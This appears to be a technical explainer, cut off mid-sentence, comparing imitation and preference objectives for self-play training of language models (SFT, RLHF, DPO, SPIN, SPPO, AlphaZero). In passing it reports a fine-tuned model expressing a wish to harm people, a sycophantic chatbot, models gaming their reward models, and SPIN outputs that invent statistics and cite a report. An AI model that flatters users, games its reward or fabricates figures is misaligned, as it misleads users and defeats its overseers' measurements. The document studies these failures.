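# Choosing the objective for self-play training of language models: imitating data or aligning to preferences

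## Base models, fine-tuning and self-play

Self-play trains a computer program by having it play against copies of itself. A rule scores the outcome of each game, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that it scores better next time. Some of the strongest backgammon, Go and chess programs learned this way. In the 2020s researchers applied the method to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The rules of Go determine who has won, but no rule determines which of two letters of condolence is better, so the designer has to choose the *payoff*, the rule that scores each response.

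Some payoffs reward a model for resembling text that people wrote, while others reward it for producing output that a *judge* prefers. The judge may be a person, another model or the model itself. Each payoff has a *stopping point*, the behaviour at which training gives no further incentive to change. When the payoff rewards resemblance, the model reaches this point once it reproduces the data, whereas the stopping point for a judge's preferences is different and depends on the judge.

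### What a base model learns

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt $x$, it produces a response $y$ one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{j} p_\theta(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, is called a *policy*. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards.

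Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. This stage is called pre-training, and a model that has had no further training is a *base model*. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain why this simple task teaches a model so much. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, a model needs the procedure for long multiplication. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, it needs some representation of what each of them believes and wants. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way *personas*, and credit the idea to earlier writers.

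The training text includes writing by careful doctors, quacks, patient teachers and internet trolls, and a base model can continue a text in the style of any of them. The training objective depends only on how probable each continuation is given the text so far, so it does not rank these styles by quality. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

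A base model does not answer questions by default. Given a question about the capital of France, it may well continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common on the web. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with fragments of news, search queries and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and Bush's dates in office, then stopped.

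A prompt alone can achieve some of the effect of that further training. Marks and colleagues describe an early method in which developers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. The model was still only predicting text, but after those examples the most likely continuation was another helpful answer.

### Supervised fine-tuning and KL divergence

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model on a smaller and more selective body of data. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) the data are demonstrations: prompts paired with responses that somebody considers good. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, write the loss, the quantity that training drives down, as

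$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q,\;y\sim p_{\text{data}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The SFT loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a demonstrated response, with prompts drawn from the distribution $q$. The loss is lowest when $p_\theta$ equals $p_{\text{data}}$, the distribution of the demonstrations, so SFT is an *imitation objective*. According to the RLHF Book, developers use the same loss for SFT as for pre-training, but they change the data, use a much smaller learning rate, and count only the response tokens towards the loss.

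How far a model still is from that stopping point has an exact measure. The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) from a distribution $P$ to a distribution $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Take the misconception again, and suppose that half the training answers state the truth and half the misconception, so that $P=(0.5,\,0.5)$. A model $Q$ gives the true answer 90% of the time. With natural logarithms,

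$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.1}\approx 0.51$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.37$$

The order of the two distributions matters more at the extremes. If $Q$ always gives the true answer, the first quantity becomes infinite while the second rises only to about 0.69. SFT minimises the first, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$, which pushes a model to cover everything in its data, whereas minimising the second lets it concentrate on a part. In the example, the model that is right 90% of the time scores worse on imitation, with an SFT loss of about 1.20, than a less truthful model that repeats the misconception half the time, with a loss of about 0.69.

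Developers try to fix this by choosing better demonstrations, but demonstrations can teach more than their author intended. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests. In unrelated conversations, the model then also expressed a wish to harm people. Their explanation is that each training example is evidence about what sort of character would write such a reply. This fits the finding that the wider misbehaviour does not appear when the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. They are unsure how fully this explains the behaviour of AI assistants.

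Most papers on self-play for language models start from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), though their wording can obscure this. Chen and colleagues start with zephyr-7b-sft-full, which is Mistral-7B fine-tuned on chat dialogues, but call it the base model when they report their gains. Rafailov and colleagues use "base reference policy" to mean the model after SFT. Developers now also run reinforcement learning on mathematics problems directly from base models in the strict sense, which have had no fine-tuning. When self-play starts from a fine-tuned model, however, demonstrations have already trained the model to write like an assistant, so the experiment doesn't show how self-play would have changed the base model.

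### Learning from human preferences

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses this fact. OpenAI set the standard recipe with InstructGPT in 2022. It ran SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, fitted a model of human preferences to comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

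The middle step needs a theory of how comparisons come about. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which supposes that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Developers fit a *reward model*, usually a language model that outputs a single number, so that its scores make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible.

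The policy $\pi$ then trains to earn a high score without straying far from a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood after SFT:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The number $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The KL term here takes the two distributions in the opposite order from the one in SFT. As Lambert explains in a lecture that accompanies his book, developers estimate it on samples from the policy, so it penalises responses that the reference model would rarely give. Training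 a model on samples it generates as it trains is called *on-policy* training.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all responses, and makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ back in. For each prompt the objective becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first is largest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$.

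RLHF trained to its optimum reweights the reference model. A response that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero, however high its score. In the misconception example, the reference model is at 50/50 and the true answer scores one point higher. The optimal policy gives the true answer 73% of the time at $\beta=1$, 88% at $\beta=0.5$, and more than 99.99% at $\beta=0.1$. The judges prefer the true answer by the same 73% majority in all three cases. A small $\beta$ turns that majority into near-certainty, which helps when the majority is right. RLHF's objective is a *preference objective*, meaning that its stopping point depends on which responses the judge prefers, as well as on the reference model and $\beta$.

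Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can read the solution backwards. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, which nobody can afford to compute over all possible responses. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on pairs. Let $s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ be the score that the policy itself implies for a response, and call the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. The loss is then

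$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a larger step when the policy's implied scores rank the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. On sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as standard RLHF or better. The original form of DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it is not on-policy. Much of the self-play work on language models keeps a similar loss but changes where the pairs come from.

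None of this guarantees an *aligned* model, meaning one that behaves as people, on reflection, want it to. Comparisons record what particular judges preferred at the time, often after a quick look, and the reward model only estimates those preferences. Lambert calls the accuracy of a reward model "a proxy for a proxy". He recounts how, in 2025, OpenAI trained a sycophantic model, one too ready to flatter and agree. Its offline benchmarks looked good and users preferred it in A/B tests, but expert testers felt that something was off.

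### Self-play in board games

Designers of board-game programs don't face this problem, which is a large part of why self-play succeeded in board games first. Its use there goes back to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a later landmark, the backgammon program TD-Gammon. A neural network estimated the chances of each outcome from a given position and picked the most promising move for both sides. During each game, the learning algorithm moved the network's earlier estimates towards its later ones, and at the end towards the actual result. Training started from random weights, and the first games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games.

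Tesauro could compare the self-taught network with Neurogammon, a program he had earlier trained on the recorded games of experts. After 200,000 games against itself, and with no information beyond the positions of the pieces, the network played about as well as Neurogammon. With Neurogammon's hand-designed features added, it played far better. A later version lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. Tesauro thought doing without human teachers had an advantage, because a program that imitates experts learns their mistakes too, and backgammon experts had reversed many firm beliefs over the previous twenty years.

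Go provides a sharper version of the same comparison. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, dropped the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe its training loop in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A network proposes moves and estimates who will win. A tree search, which explores possible continuations, uses these outputs to find better moves than the network proposes alone. The program plays a game against itself, using the search to choose every move, and the rules score the result as +1 or −1. The network then trains to predict that result and to match the search's choices, and the loop repeats. Part of this training is imitation, with a log-likelihood loss like that of SFT, but the network imitates the stronger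 moves found by its own search instead of human moves.

In the AlphaGo Zero experiments, resembling good players and winning were different goals, and both could be measured. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted expert moves more accurately than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

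*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi under the name AlphaZero. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. AlphaZero used a general algorithm but trained a separate network for each game. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

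### Nash equilibrium

In game theory, the point where self-play stops, if it stops, is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Always playing rock is not an equilibrium strategy, because an opponent can switch to paper and win every round. Playing rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each is better but still exploitable, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of +0.25. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. Every alternative then averages exactly zero, so neither player can do better by changing.

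Self-play may not reach this equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that learns only to beat its latest copy will cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating each previous version without improving overall. Earlier research had led people to expect similar oscillations in Go, but Silver and colleagues saw none while training AlphaGo Zero. This does not prove that AlphaGo Zero reached an equilibrium, because matches test a player only against the opponents it faces.

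The idea carries over to language if two policies answer the same prompt and a judge picks the better answer. An equilibrium policy in this preference game is one that no other policy beats more than half the time. Rafailov and colleagues refer to it as the *von Neumann winner*. If the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each response a score, then always giving the highest-scoring response is an equilibrium policy. But a judge can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as in rock-paper-scissors, and no set of scores can reproduce that pattern. An equilibrium still exists in that case, and its policy chooses among several answers at random.

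## Why the payoff is the hard part

Self-play repeats a short loop, and most of the loop carries over from Go to language with little change. The payoff does not.

### The parts of the loop

Each round starts from a prompt, which in Go is a position on the board. The current model and an opponent, usually a copy of the same model, each produce a response, and the payoff scores both. An update makes the responses that scored well more likely, while a reference model limits how far the current model can move. The updated model then becomes the opponent.

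Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), from Chen and colleagues, takes its prompts from an SFT dataset, where each prompt has a demonstrated response. The latest copy of the model answers the same prompts. A loss much like DPO's then trains the next copy on pairs in which the demonstration is always the winner and the latest copy's answer is the loser. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar loop without demonstrations. In this method, SPPO, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, and a small preference model estimates how often each one would beat the others.

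| Part | AlphaZero | SPIN | SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Board position | Prompt from an SFT dataset | Prompt alone |
| Response | Move chosen by search | Demonstrated response | Sample from the current policy |
| Opponent's response | Move by the same network | Sample from the latest copy | Other samples from the current policy |
| Payoff | Rules score the final position −1, 0 or +1 | Demonstration wins | Estimated win rate |
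| Update | Predict the result, match the search | DPO-like loss on the pair | Raise responses that win more than half the time, lower the rest |
| Reference model | None | Latest copy | Current policy, renewed each round |

Wu and colleagues describe several earlier methods as the same repeated rounds with different ways of labelling the winner. In self-rewarding training, for instance, the model compares its own responses. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point formally, fitting SPIN, SPPO and two other preference methods into a single game between a policy and a reward function. These methods differ in how they measure distance, but mainly in whether they aim at demonstrated responses or a judge's preferences.

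The designer has some freedom in choosing the parts of self-play other than the payoff, such as which player generates the games. AlphaGo Zero used the best player so far, and replaced it only when a new one won more than 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used its latest network. According to Silver and colleagues, it still won 60 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. Both programs learned to win at Go because both were trained on results decided by the rules of the game.

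In SPPO, the reference model moves with the policy, which keeps each step small but doesn't limit how far the policy moves overall. *RSPO* (2025) points out that after many rounds the policy may write responses very different from its original ones, and SPPO's preference model, which has only 0.4 billion parameters, may misjudge them. A penalty tied to the original SFT model, as in RLHF, reduces this risk but also changes which policy training ends with.

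### Scoring a game and scoring an answer

The rules of Go take almost no effort to apply, and no clever play can change how they score a game. The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's secret ingredient may be holding back LLM capabilities* recounts a thought experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy imagines AlphaGo without this advantage. People compare board positions and pick the ones they prefer. About 100,000 such comparisons train a reward model, and AlphaGo learns from that model's scores instead of from wins.

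A Go programmer could find a reward model's mistakes by playing the games to the end, but a summary of an article has no final position to score. In remarks quoted by Willison (2024), Karpathy called the reward models behind chatbots "just a vibe check" and asked what the objective reward would be for telling a joke. Reinforcement learning has since advanced a great deal in mathematics and programming, where software can check many answers, but it still has no such check for jokes.

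Chen and colleagues call finding a good reward function the primary challenge in fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. SPIN avoids this problem by always treating the demonstrations as better than the model's own responses. In a forum discussion of *Absolute Zero*, a method in which a model sets itself coding tasks, one participant argued that people do not know what they want from an AI precisely enough to turn it into code. If so, a more accurate preference model would solve only part of the problem.

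A payoff can look sensible on every pair of responses and still produce a model nobody intended. One way to test a payoff is to work out where self-play training would stop, and then ask whether people would want a model that behaves that way. The payoff in Go passes this test because training would stop at play that no opponent can beat.

The test doesn't account for how quickly training moves, and real runs often end before they reach the stopping point. The proof that SPIN stops only when the model matches the data assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the data exactly. The guarantee for SPPO applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, and quadrupling the number of rounds only halves its error bound. The stopping point is therefore best read as a sign of which way a payoff pushes the model.

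### One question with three answers

Suppose the prompt is "Why is summer warmer than winter?" Response A attributes the difference to the Earth's changing distance from the Sun. Response B says the tilt of the Earth's axis matters because it brings one hemisphere closer to the Sun. Response C correctly explains that the tilt brings a higher Sun and longer days. In the training data, A makes up 60% of the responses to this prompt, B 30% and C 10%. The judge prefers C to A with probability 0.8, C to B with probability 0.7, and B to A with probability 0.6.

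The imitation update, which Chen and colleagues derive for SPIN, is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y)\;\propto\;p(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{p(y)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

The preference update, which SPPO approximates, is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y)\;\propto\;p(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,w(y)\big)$$

Here $w(y)$ is the win rate of $y$, the chance that the judge prefers $y$ to a response drawn from the current policy $p$. $\propto$ means "in proportion to", so the last step is to rescale the three numbers to add up to one. A larger $\lambda$ makes the imitation steps smaller, and a larger $\eta$ makes the preference steps larger. We set both to 2.

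The starting policy gives responses A, B and C a probability of 1/3 each. With $\lambda=2$, the imitation update makes each new probability proportional to the square root of $p\cdot p_{\text{data}}$, which gives about 0.473 for A, 0.334 for B and 0.193 for C. For the preference update, A ties with itself, beats B with probability 0.4 and beats C with probability 0.2, so its win rate is $(0.5+0.4+0.2)/3\approx0.367$. The win rates of B and C are 0.467 and 0.667, and the new probabilities are about 0.247 for A, 0.302 for B and 0.451 for C. After one step from the same policy, the most likely response is A under the imitation payoff and C under the preference payoff.

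If the policy starts at the data shares, roughly where a model stands after successful SFT, the ratio in the imitation update equals one for every response. The update therefore leaves the policy unchanged, even though the judge would pick C over A four times out of five. The preference update moves the policy to about 0.522, 0.319 and 0.159.

With these preferences, C's win rate exceeds A's by 0.3 and B's by 0.2, whatever the current mixture. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of C against A by $e^{0.6}\approx1.82$, and training converges to always answering C, which is also the Nash equilibrium of this game.

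| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data shares, where imitation stops | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Preference, 1 round from the data shares | 0.522 | 0.319 | 0.159 |
| Preference, 5 rounds | 0.175 | 0.238 | 0.587 |
| Preference, 10 rounds | 0.014 | 0.051 | 0.935 |
| Reversed judge, 1 round from the data shares | 0.666 | 0.273 | 0.061 |
| Reversed judge, 10 rounds | 0.936 | 0.063 | 0.0004 |

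A KL penalty towards a fixed reference model would stop the policy sooner. With the data shares as the reference and a penalty strength of $\beta=0.1$, the policy stops at 0.175, 0.238 and 0.587, exactly the mixture that the unpenalised game reaches after five rounds.

The last two rows of the table reverse every preference, so the judge now picks A over C with probability 0.8. The judge may prefer A because the familiar explanation sounds more convincing. The prompt, the update and the step size are unchanged, but self-play now ends with all the probability on A. The model therefore never gives the correct answer, which an imitating model would have given one time in ten.

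### What a good payoff requires

Training can improve on its data only if the payoff measures more than resemblance to that data. A payoff can end up measuring only resemblance even if nobody intends it to. For example, a judge trained to tell human text from model text can't distinguish them once the two match, so it no longer provides a useful signal. In the simplest case, a model trains on its own unselected responses, which it already matches, so training changes nothing apart from sampling noise.

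Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human responses limits the performance SPIN can reach, and suggest a target that changes during training. Li and colleagues argue that every method in their framework is limited by its target, including the preference methods. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how high the limit is. In Go, the limit is perfect play, which left AlphaZero room to surpass every human player. A language model would also have room to improve if its judge could recognise answers better than any in the data.

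Any payoff that replaces resemblance to the data must also track what people want. Imitation has a safeguard, because a model that reproduces its data exactly behaves no worse than the data. A preference objective lacks this safeguard. Karpathy warned that RLHF cannot run for long because the model soon learns to game its reward model. Participants in the *Absolute Zero* discussion similarly said that a model can hack a reward signal in a way that it cannot hack human data.

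### How long the gains last

A common view is that self-training stops working after two or three rounds. The usual explanation is that a model that has just learned to give only the answers it rates highly has no better ones left to pick out. In Go, by contrast, a game between equally strong players still has a winner and a loser.

The evidence from imitation mostly fits this view, as the arithmetic of the example predicts. In the example, three imitation rounds from the uniform start close nearly nine tenths of the gap in A's share. In the SPIN experiments, the average benchmark score rose by 2.66 points in the first round, 1.32 in the second and about one more over the next two combined. *SPACE* (2025), which compares SPIN with a more stable variant, also found that most of the improvement came in the first two rounds, and that SPIN's scores fell after their peak. *FormulaSPIN* (2026)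 trained a model in the same way to write spreadsheet formulas. Its accuracy on one test set rose from 63.4% to 69.1% in four rounds and then stayed around 69%. However, about 12% of the formulas it generated for training still failed to match the demonstrations when run, so the model levelled off before it reached the theoretical stopping point.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied base models, in the strict sense, using each model's own ratings as the payoff. Each model wrote many solutions to a problem, rated them, and trained on those it rated highest. The gain available in each round is the accuracy of the selected solutions minus the accuracy of all of them. This gain fell to about zero within a handful of rounds, at a rate that did not depend on the model's size, and the solutions became less varied. A good payoff meets only one of the three conditions that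 Song and colleagues name for improvement, which is that the ratings carry information about the quality of the responses. The responses must also differ in quality, and the update must pass the selection on to the next model.

This helps explain why models also stop improving when the correct answers are known. *Better, Faster* (2026) tracked STaR and ReST-EM, two methods that train a model on its own successful solutions, over five rounds of medical exam questions. Accuracy rose and then fell, possibly because the model overfitted to easy questions. In *EvoCoT* (2025), models built chains of reasoning from questions with given answers, and most stopped improving after one or two rounds. Once a model answers a question correctly every time, checking the answer gives all its responses the same score, so the model can't learn any more from that question.

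Some newer methods change the tasks as the model improves, and their gains tend to last longer. *R-Diverse* (2026) compared a new method, designed to keep the training problems varied, with an older one, R-Zero. Both train a model on mathematics problems generated by self-play. With R-Zero, a 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 42.9 between the third and fifth rounds, while with the new method it improved throughout. *SCOPE* (2026) reports gains through six rounds on open-ended tasks such as research and planning. The average score rose from 37.7 to 44.8, but three quarters of the increase came in the first three rounds, and the last round added only 0.4 points.

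Scale also helps. In *Tool-R0* (2026), which trained models to use software tools, a larger model showed no sign of levelling off after five rounds. *SWE-growth* (2026) found that a larger pool of programming tasks supported more useful rounds, though the benefit was modest. Increasing the pool from 101 source tasks to 1,000 raised the score on repairing software from 32.0% to 33.3%, but lowered the score on the TerminalBench benchmark from 17.5% to 16.1%.

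The two-or-three-round limit therefore applies more to training on fixed data or fixed questions than to self-training in general. Gains continue as long as the payoff can separate a model's better responses from its worse ones. The rules of Go can separate better play from worse at every level, and AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps, though each step was much smaller than one of these rounds. But a long run of gains doesn't show that the payoff is good. With the reversed judge, the policy in the example improves by the judge's standard in every round while the correct answer disappears.

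## Objectives that reward resembling the data

Chen and colleagues published SPIN in January 2024 and believed it was the first use of AlphaGo Zero's style of self-play to improve a language model. They started from the observation that after supervised fine-tuning on a set of demonstrations, a model's own answers to the same prompts are still noticeably worse. One prompt was about how most commuters travel in Southampton. The demonstration answer was that buses have historically been the most popular choice, with a caveat that no current data was available. The fine-tuned model's answer was that 55% of commuters drive, 23% use public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk, figures that it had probably made up.

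### The SPIN game

Each round trains a new model to distinguish the demonstrations from answers generated by the old model, which has parameters $\theta_t$. The derivation splits this task into two parts and then combines them.

One job belongs to a scoring function $f(x,y)$, which should give high scores to demonstrations and low scores to the old model's answers. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big)\big],\qquad \ell(t)=\log(1+e^{-t})$$

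where $y$ is the demonstration for the prompt $x$ and $y'$ is the old model's answer. The loss is small when the demonstration outscores the answer by a wide margin. Maximising the margin directly would let the scores grow without limit, so Chen and colleagues chose the logistic loss $\ell$, which levels off as the margin grows.

The other job is to write answers that score highly under $f$, with a KL penalty that keeps the new policy close to the old one:

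$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[f(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta_t}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

This is the RLHF objective with $f$ as the reward and the old model as the reference model, so its solution has the same form, $p(y\mid x)\propto p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)\exp(f(x,y)/\lambda)$. The merger uses the same step as DPO. SPIN considers only scoring functions of the form $\lambda\log(p_\theta/p_{\theta_t})$, where $p_\theta$ is itself a language model. Finding the best scoring function of this kind also yields the policy that scores highest under it, and a single loss remains:

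$$L_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta,\theta_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The demonstration wins every pair, even when the model's answer is better.

### Where SPIN stops

Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, SPIN stops if and only if the model matches the data. Suppose first that it does match. Then $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, so each pair of answers is equally likely in either order. A change to the model that produces a margin of $m$ in one order produces $-m$ in the other. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average of $\ell(m)$ and $\ell(-m)$ is never less than $\ell(0)$, so no change to the model can lower the loss. The loss is then $\log 2\approx0.693$, the same as for a detector that guesses at random.

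If the model does not match the data, then for a small enough $\lambda$ some other setting of the parameters has a lower loss. The proof evaluates the loss at parameters that reproduce the data exactly, which it assumes to exist. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, that loss falls below $\log 2$, at an initial rate proportional to

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_{\theta_t})+\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta_t}\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})$$

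which is positive whenever the two distributions differ.

A second theorem gives the result of each round, if training finds the exact minimum. The best possible score for an answer is $\log(p_{\text{data}}/p_{\theta_t})$, plus a constant for each prompt. Setting $\lambda\log(p_\theta/p_{\theta_t})$ equal to this score gives the imitation update from the previous section, which one can also write as

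$$p_{\theta_{t+1}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)^{\,1-1/\lambda}\;p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)^{\,1/\lambda}$$

When $\lambda=1$, the new model doesn't depend on the old one, and SPIN would match the data distribution in a single round. Larger values move the model only part of the way there, while smaller values overshoot. Below one half, each round leaves the model further from the data than it was before. Suppose the data split evenly between two answers and the model gives the first one 60% of the time. After one exact round, the model would give it 58% of the time at $\lambda=5$, 50% at $\lambda=1$, and about 2.5% at $\lambda=0.1$.

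Chen and colleagues take the formula as further confirmation that SPIN converges to the data, yet they set $\lambda$ to 0.1 in the first three rounds of their experiments and raised it to 5 only in the last. Their training did not diverge, presumably because two passes over the data at a very low learning rate stop far short of the exact minimum. The theorems establish where SPIN would stop changing the model, but whether a real run gets there depends on how early each round stops.

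### The original results

Chen and colleagues started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, the fine-tuned Mistral model, and sampled 50,000 prompts from UltraChat200k, the dataset it had been fine-tuned on. From the second round on, they also kept the previous round's answers, doubling the number of pairs to 100,000. They tested the models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, and on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten.

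| Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard average | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26.76 | 35.10 | 35.78 | 38.06 | 38.97 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 43.73 | 49.18 | 55.17 | 54.91 | 54.90 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 60.92 | 60.03 | 59.34 | 59.93 | 59.99 |
| MT-Bench | 5.94 | 6.46 | 6.65 | 6.78 | – |

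More than three quarters of the rise in the leaderboard average came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, while the MMLU score fell slightly. This is roughly what you would expect from a method that changes how a model answers without teaching it many new facts.

DPO from the same starting model, with about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, reached an average of 61.31, which SPIN passed in its second round. Running DPO after SPIN's last round raised the average by another 0.89 points and TruthfulQA from 54.90 to 60.07, so the comparisons contained useful information that SPIN had not extracted from the demonstrations.

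Chen and colleagues describe the demonstrations as human responses, but they come from UltraChat, a dataset of dialogues generated by OpenAI's Turbo models. SPIN therefore trained a Mistral model to give answers that were harder to distinguish from an OpenAI model's, which is a form of *distillation*, the training of one model on another's output. The method does not need a stronger model as a judge, but this experiment relied on one to write the answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that fixed "human" data limits how good the trained model can become, and here that limit was the quality of a 2023 chatbot's answers.

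SPIN's sample outputs also show that a model can reproduce a disclaimer from the data and still answer as if it had the missing information. One prompt is a question about how the economic growth of the English town of Horsham compares with that of its neighbours. In the demonstration, the assistant disclaims access to the latest data and refers the user to official statistics. After one round of SPIN, the model opened with the same disclaimer but then described Horsham's economy. After three rounds, it followed the disclaimer with a growth forecast of 2.3% a year, which it attributed to a 2019 report by PwC. On another prompt, about whether two addresses in Bonn were the same place, it answered incorrectly before SPIN and after the first round, and correctly from the second round on.

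### Adversarial imitation learning

SPIN's two jobs appeared in earlier methods. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), introduced in 2014, one network produces images or other data while a second learns to tell them from real examples. Ho and Ermon applied the idea to behaviour in 2016 with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). One network acts, for instance by controlling a simulated robot, and another learns a reward that is high for an expert's actions and low for the first network's. Such methods are called *adversarial imitation learning*. The alternative, *behavioural cloning*, trains directly on the expert's actions, and SFT is its equivalent for language models.

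Li and colleagues prove that SPIN belongs to the adversarial family. They write the whole family as a game between a reward $r$ and a policy $\pi$:

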